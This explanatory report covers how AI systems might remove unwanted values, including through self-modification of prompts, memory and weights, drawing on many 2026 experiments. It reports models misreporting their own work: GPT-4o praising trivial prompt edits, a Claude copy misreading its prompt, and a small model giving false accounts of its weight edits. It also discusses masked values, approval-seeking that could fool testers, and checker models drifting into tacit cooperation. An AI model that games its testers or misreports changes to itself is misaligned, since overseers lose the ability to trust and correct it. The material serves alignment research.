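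Filtering training data worked less well for dispositions than for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Earlier studies had even found some filtered models easier to attack, possibly because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for technical knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. A model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, and can learn what it needs from almost anywhere.

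Values learned from rewards are even harder to remove, because there may be no document to delete. The keys agent learned to hoard from rewards in harmless mazes, and the remedy was to add mazes rather than remove any. Similarly, if a language model learns from rewards to seek its grader's approval, deleting every text about graders might slow that learning, but the rewards would still favour approval-seeking.

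Filtering can also miss a value that comes from another model's outputs. If number sequences written by a teacher model can pass on its liking for owls, a filter that searches for mentions of owls will not remove the sequences. Developers would need to know which model wrote the data and whether that model had the value.

Only gradient routing and blocking a subspace have shown encouraging results on anything close to a learned goal. Neither trial tested whether the disposition returned after the protection was removed.

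| Remedy | Stage | What developers must know beforehand | Main cost | Values or knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Original training | Some of the examples that teach the unwanted behaviour | Weaker general performance | Mostly knowledge; also goals in a small grid world |
| Blocking a subspace | Fine-tuning | The subspace that the disposition will use | Loss of the narrow behaviour being trained | Emergent misalignment |
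| Minor-component unlearning | Finished network | Examples to forget | Little in the best combination, more with RMU | Knowledge only |
| BLADE | Finished network | Examples to forget and to keep | Usually 1.5 to 2 times the training time | Knowledge only |
| Distillation after suppression | New or partly reset network | Enough examples to suppress the behaviour first | Up to a full training run; some loss of ability if the repair is short | Knowledge and abilities only |
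| Pretraining filtering | Before training | Which topics to exclude | A new model trained from scratch | Works for knowledge; inconsistent for toxic behaviour |

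## When the agent edits itself

An AI system could also want to remove one of its own values, and some systems can already change themselves. Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, training data or weights, or to its successor. For example, a more capable keys agent might be built on a language model, keep notes between mazes and be able to open its own weight files. It might notice that it gathers keys it can't use, work out that this lowers its score, and want to stop valuing keys for their own sake. The closest experiments studied models that edited themselves for other reasons, so applying their results to an unwanted value is mostly inference.

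An agent can coherently want not to want something. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) discusses second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. One of its examples is an addict who wants a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt writes that when this addict takes the drug anyway, he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College course notes). The addict's wish is sincere, but he still has the craving. Similarly, the keys agent could have a real disposition to get rid of its hoarding but no edit that does so.

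The agent could try to edit itself in several places. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares them by how easily people can inspect and undo a change. A self-description is plain text that anyone can read and restore. Stored memories are also readable, but their effect on later decisions is harder to see. Changes to the weights are the hardest to inspect or reverse, and Tallam notes that they alter the system that interprets the instructions in the self-description.

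### Rewriting its own instructions

The agent's system prompt is the easiest thing for it to change. It could add a line telling itself to collect only the keys it needs, try a few mazes, and keep the line if the hoarding stops.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov set no goal in some runs, asked for a happier version of the model in others, and asked for a better version in the rest. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54. Most runs had a limit of 20 revisions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

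Stroganov then checked whether revisions from the "better" runs had improved anything. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. A judge picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and the verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The audit left out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available.

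| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The judge could not reliably tell any of the 20 GPT-4o revisions from the prompt before it. GPT-4o's notes were much more positive. It described its 50th revision as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mainly swapped adjectives and section titles, such as "Adaptive" for "Dynamic". GPT-5.1's revisions more often made its answers worse. Most of the wins for the Claude models came from their first revision, which replaced an empty prompt.

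No model allowed for noise in its own tests. Stroganov searched 631 notes and declarations from these runs and found no mention that a difference between two answers might be due to chance. No model repeated a question to check. This would be a serious weakness for the keys agent. If it still hoarded in 30% of mazes, it would have about a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing three test mazes in a row.

The judge in the audit was the same model running under its old prompt, so the results show which differences each model could detect, not whether its behaviour stayed the same. Nobody asked the models to give up a value. Their stated values were quite persistent, with clarity, curiosity and honesty appearing in most runs of every model. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without a self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other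 model's, which suggests that much of what a model writes about itself comes from values it already has.

Adding a line to the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can mask a value stored in them but can't remove it. The keys agent might follow the new line in ordinary mazes but hoard keys again when something resembles its original training, much as models with conditional misalignment misbehaved when they encountered a cue. It might also apply the line too broadly and leave behind keys it needs.

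### Clearing what it remembers

Notes that an agent wrote before changing its self-description can keep the old behaviour going. Tallam tested the reverse case by restoring an assistant's original self-description after it had acquired a new style. The assistant, GPT-4.1 mini, was first instructed to be careful and open about uncertainty, then to give quick, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the new description, it dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence, and it chose which exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

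GPT-4.1 scored the assistant's answers to five difficult tasks, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 before the change, 7.0 under the new description, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the old one. The share of the shift that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The restored assistant also no longer behaved as its own description specified. It scored 3.6 for matching that description, compared with 7.0 in every other condition.

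This was a small demonstration with one assistant model. The stored exchanges recorded users who liked quick answers, so the assistant may have been serving their apparent wishes rather than keeping a trait. In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam used a fixed memory of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the ten test tasks. After the restoration, the responses were still about 80% as far in meaning from the original ones as they had been under the edited description with the memory. However, Tallam notes that the pilot can't distinguish a lingering effect of the edited style from the effect of adding any extra text to the model's input. The stored answers were also short, which may have encouraged short responses.

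One advantage of text over weights is that an agent can restore it exactly. If the weights haven't changed, putting back the old description and deleting the whole memory gives the model the same input as before. This would undo a habit that came only from the notes, but not a pull towards keys that formed over 200 million steps of training.

Deleting the whole memory would also erase whatever else the agent had learned. A note such as "took all ten keys, then found the short way to the last chest" records both a useful route and an example of hoarding, so useful knowledge and an unwanted value can be entangled in memory too. The agent could rewrite such notes one by one, but if it kept hoarding, it would keep writing new ones. No experiment has tested this kind of selective editing on an unwanted value.

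### Trying not to think about it

The agent could try to suppress the value whenever it comes up, without changing its text or weights. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a much simpler version of this in Claude models. The models had to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely their activations on the sentence aligned with a vector for that word, using other unrelated words as a baseline.

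Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but most still represented it above baseline when told not to. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the signal faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models, the signal was still present in the final layer.

An instruction not to think about aquariums mentions aquariums, so some internal representation of them is unsurprising. A single word is also very different from a value that steers choices across many situations. Still, the newer models show how an agent could mask something, keeping it out of its outputs while its middle layers continue to represent it.

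By analogy, a keys agent that told itself to ignore spare keys might keep its representation of them active by doing so. It would need some of that representation anyway to recognise the keys it should fetch. Activations also last only as long as the input that produces them, so the agent would have to repeat the effort in every maze, including those where it didn't realise that the old value was influencing it.

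### Opening its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) that a language model had improved itself by editing its own weights. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights its marked answers to maths problems and access to its weights, and let it run itself up to 20 times per session. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

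In one session, the model found that most of its answers ran out of space, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It used the difference between its activations on finished and unfinished answers as a direction. Its first edits, in the later layers, made results worse, so it dropped them. It then removed 5% of the direction from two matrices in layer 8. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was barely statistically significant.

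Fan and colleagues then added a check on practice problems that the model could not see. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions with this check and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Smaller models did badly at the same task. One with 9 billion weights added random noise to itself, which cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and submitted the result.

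In these sessions the editor always started from the original weights. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) let each edited model make the next edit, which is closer to an agent that shapes its own successor. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion weights proposed changes, and a fixed program kept those that improved its score on practice questions. Accuracy on a school maths test rose from 11.8% to 61.0% for one selected model, and further editing of another model brought the best result to 62.2%.

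The small model showed little understanding of what it was doing. For the edit behind the 61.0% result, it claimed to be undoing an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but it multiplied by that number again. Its explanation of another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." In the setting with the smallest practice batches, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate questions. In that same setting, random edits did about as well as the model's own on the school maths test, though not on a harder one. An editor that kept its original weights did about as well on average as one that changed along with the solver, so getting better at maths didn't noticeably make the model better at editing.

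These results make self-editing a practical possibility, but both teams had known correct answers to check against, and whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on the values of the model checking it. Removing a disposition may also be harder than fixing a tendency to ramble. Nadaf's weight edits failed to remove misalignment, but they were poorly targeted, because the directions they used overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. Nadaf has not yet tried editing the better-matched subspace after training.

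An agent's edit to its own weights could fail in the same ways as a developer's, so the agent would still have to check that it kept its useful skills and run a retraining test on a copy of itself.

### Judging with the value under repair

The main new difficulty is that the system being repaired also decides whether the repair worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that an AI able to change itself will fix whatever it currently considers a flaw, which may not be what people would consider one (*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

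*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* contrasts two kinds of fault. An AI that makes bad predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to drop that goal, because it sees that the goal leads to giant cheesecakes, which it wants. According to the paper, an AI might even discard a trait that people would like it to keep. For example, it could treat curiosity as a crude way of estimating the value of information and replace it with an explicit calculation.

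This argument is strongest for an AI that has no wish to change. The keys agent does have one. It also has other values, including opening chests, that count against hoarding. But the old value could still distort its judgement of the result. Suppose it compares edited copies of itself by the score

chests opened + w × spare keys collected,

where w is the weight that spare keys still have in its judgement. One copy opens 2.9 chests per maze on average and collects no spare keys. Another opens 2.8 and collects four. An agent that cared only about chests would choose the first copy, but any w above 0.025 makes the second one win. The agent need not write this formula down. The same bias could affect which mazes it picks for the test, or which disappointing results it decides to check again. It could also overcorrect and choose a copy that avoids keys altogether.

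A repair experiment by Fan and colleagues shows how much an undamaged model can help. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of their 27-billion-weight model, after which the copy solved no problems. The original model traced the fault to the right matrix and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The damaged copy never had to diagnose itself, whereas an agent with an unwanted value may have no undamaged version to do the work.

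Automated improvement can also turn a mistaken standard into lasting damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly pointed out missing tax clauses, and a judge that marked this as an error because a label was reversed. The program improving the agent then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised its score but made its work worse. The cause was a data bug rather than a value, but a judge that still favoured hoarding could mislead the process in the same way.

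A 2026 experiment measured how a judge's preferences change a model's learned value over repeated rounds of training. The researcher fine-tuned two language models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, to prefer risky gambles or to produce insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two that did best, and the model trained on those. After each round, the researcher measured the value again on separate prompts.

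Two measurements predicted much of what happened. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The predicted gap between the answers the judge keeps and the whole set is

spread × agreement,

and training moves the model roughly to the average of the answers it keeps. For example, suppose the agent's hoarding scores 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.30. A judge with an agreement of −0.5 would lower it to about 0.45 in one round. A judge that still slightly favoured hoarding, with an agreement of +0.1, would raise it to about 0.63. If all six answers involved the same amount of hoarding, the spread would be zero and no judge could change the value by choosing among them.

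This rule predicted a run's final value from first-round measurements alone with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. But agreement drifted during training, and some runs that differed only in their random seed moved in opposite directions. The experiment also varied the judge, so it does not isolate the case of a model that judges using the value it is removing from itself.

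One of its runs suggests that the obvious remedy, using an older version of the model as the judge, may fail. The judge was the base model, which lacked the fine-tuned preference for risk, yet risk-seeking still rose close to the top of the scale. The researcher reversed the trend by switching to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer. An earlier version of the keys agent might likewise not hoard, yet still accept hoarding when used as the judge.

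### What the agent can report about itself

The agent might try to check the result by asking itself whether it still values spare keys. Self-reports contain some information. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.79 between how harmful fine-tuned models rate themselves and how harmful they are. The self-ratings also changed after corrective training.

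But a mask could also affect self-reports, since they are outputs too. If a correction stopped the keys agent from hoarding in blue-walled mazes but not elsewhere, the agent might accurately describe its behavior there without being able to predict what it would do in grey-walled ones. This is an inference from how masks work, and researchers could test it by asking conditionally misaligned models about themselves with and without the cue.

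Models are also unreliable at observing their own processing. When Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations, the best models noticed and named it only about 20% of the time, even at a suitable layer and strength. Models can be wrong about their instructions too. In one of Stroganov's conversations, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times in its prompt. The word did not appear there, and the copy admitted the mistake only after the version testing it pointed this out.

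### Values that grow back

Some values may return because the rest of the system rebuilds them. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel thinks that if someone deleted the statement of a goal from most present AI systems, nothing would bring it back. But a person's honesty is also present in their habits, memories and relationships, which could restore it. Goertzel says that a mind possesses a goal, rather than merely storing it, when its ordinary processes rebuild the goal after damage.

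He describes this with a number for how far a system is from holding the goal securely. Ordinary thinking and repair lower the number, and damage raises it. Suppose, for example, that each round of repair removes a fifth of the remaining distance. If one edit moves the system a distance of 1 from its goal, ten rounds later the distance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That is reassuring if the value is worth keeping, but for the keys agent it would mean that a single successful edit was almost undone, and that the agent had to weaken the repair process as well as the value.

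Goertzel proposes to measure this by damaging copies of a system in controlled ways and timing how quickly the goal recovers. He has worked out the mathematics but says the experiments are still to come, so there is no evidence yet that any particular AI system restores its values unaided. A reader's comment on his essay points out that the measure records distance from the current goal and can't distinguish damage from a justified change of goal. A system that holds a value firmly could therefore reverse a correction as if it were damage.

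Goertzel's view of present systems also seems too simple. He suggests that a goal learned through rewards sits outside the network, so developers could swap the reward and leave no trace of the old goal. But Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first goal after the reward changed, and models edited to remove refusal began refusing again even though their weights still contained the edit. Both changes happened during further training, though, so they are weaker than what Goertzel has in mind, which is a value growing back on its own.

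The keys agent might relapse for a more ordinary reason, because further training in its original mazes would still reward the old value. An agent in charge of its own training could add mazes with many keys or skip updates that strengthen hoarding, but whatever remained of the old value would influence those choices.

Training a successor wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem. Distillation might not transfer the value, but the successor could still pick it up through subliminal learning. The agent would also choose the successor's training examples, starting weights and test.

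### What a capable agent could do better

An agent might still be able to remove one of its own values. Current methods are crude, and a capable agent would have resources that no person has when trying to change. It could read all its weights and save an exact copy of itself before each edit. It could run thousands of edited versions in different mazes, and retrain some of them to see whether the hoarding came back. If an edit went wrong, the edited agent could restore the saved copy, as long as it was still willing to do so.

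Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. AI agents have already found training methods that reduce several kinds of misbehaviour in other models. The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself measured before it changed anything and often withdrew edits that didn't work, while smaller models in the same family mostly guessed. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure for agents that act in an environment. It compares each changed agent with the previous night's version and keeps the change only if the improvement also appears on tasks held back for testing. Only one edit passed, and it kept working on later nights. Again, the largest of the four models found it. If this skill keeps improving with scale, today's failures may be weak evidence about what later systems can do.

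These successes all relied on checks that the model did not control. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that any system that trains on its own data needs such a check, based on a signal that doesn't reduce to the system's own preferences. Adding a second model as a checker may not be enough, it argues, because the two models can drift into tacit cooperation. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the problem of a judge that shares the fault.

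For the keys agent, outside testers could provide such a signal. Before editing itself, the agent would agree to a measure, such as the number of keys it collects beyond those it can use. The testers would choose the mazes, keep some secret, and compare the edited agent with the original and with one that never learned to hoard. They would also run the retraining test, and the agent would accept their verdict even if it preferred a different copy. The old value would then have much less influence over the result. Nobody has tried this procedure on a system that is trying to remove one of its own values.

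How well self-editing would work depends partly on the value being removed. Testers can check for key hoarding fairly directly by counting spare keys, but they have no similar measure of a wish for the grader's approval. An agent that tried to remove that wish would submit its edited self to the testers and hope that they approved. It could pass because the wish was gone, or because the wish still led it to behave as the testers wanted. To tell the difference, the testers would need situations in which the agent could not work out what they hoped to see, and these would be harder to create for a more capable agent.
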